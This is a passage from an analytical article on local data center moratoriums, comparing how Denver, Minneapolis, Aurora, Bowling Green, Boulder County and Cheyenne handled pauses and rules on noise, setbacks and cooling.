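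The title is a little unfair to Chowdhury and Moody, who were asking for time to write the rules that Brookings wants. But the warning about existing projects was right in Denver, where CoreSite kept building throughout. Aurora, Illinois, also fits the argument. Its annual reports and noise tests are the kind of oversight Brookings has in mind, and they will continue long after the pause.

Minneapolis is harder to explain this way. The city published a study of other cities' rules and data centers' local effects, took comments for 60 days and revised its proposal. That is most of what Brookings asks for, but the pause still ended without new rules because the council and mayor did not agree on them. A pause gives officials time to reach agreement, but they can also do that during the ordinary legislative calendar.

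Duininck made that objection in June, saying Minneapolis could "do all of that without the moratorium". That was possible in Bowling Green, Kentucky, where the city commission unanimously approved rules on setbacks, cooling, generators and noise, while a separate attempt at a six-month review period failed, according to WNKY's *Bowling Green approves data center regulations, rejects six-month review period*. Aurora, Colorado, tried the same approach in August but could not agree on setbacks. Unlike Aurora, Bowling Green had already written its rules when it turned down the delay, so it had little to gain from a pause. A council that has only just asked its staff for a draft has much more reason to want one.

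Boulder County, northwest of Denver, stopped taking data center applications for six months from 2 June, and its commissioners approved new rules on 10 November, according to the county's *DC-26-0003*. That was about three weeks before the pause was due to end. Denver set a pause twice as long and planned to receive its first recommendations just as it ended.

The business argument against pauses is that they scare away investment even after they end. An economic development official told Denver's council that its moratorium set "a troubling precedent", and Miles predicted similar damage in Cheyenne. The experience of the four cities can't settle whether pauses have this effect. Cheyenne has plenty of proposals, but it had them before the vote, and Esquibel said developers like its climate and workforce. Measuring the effect of a pause would require comparing many similar cities over several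 years and counting the projects developers never applied to build, which rarely leave a public record.

ABC 10 News' *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) counted nearly 500 towns, cities and counties with a moratorium or ban by October, which would be enough for a larger study. The four cases here are too few to show reliably how often pauses succeed, and Cheyenne is the only one of the four that refused a pause. The effect of a pause is also hard to separate from the politics behind it. The council in Aurora, Illinois, which voted 10-1 for a moratorium, might have passed strict rules without one.

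These cases also don't show whether strict rules improve life for the neighbors. A developer who applied in Aurora, Illinois, after March 2026 would probably still be designing or building its data center. The first evidence will more likely come from the annual noise tests at the city's existing data centers, where the complaints began.
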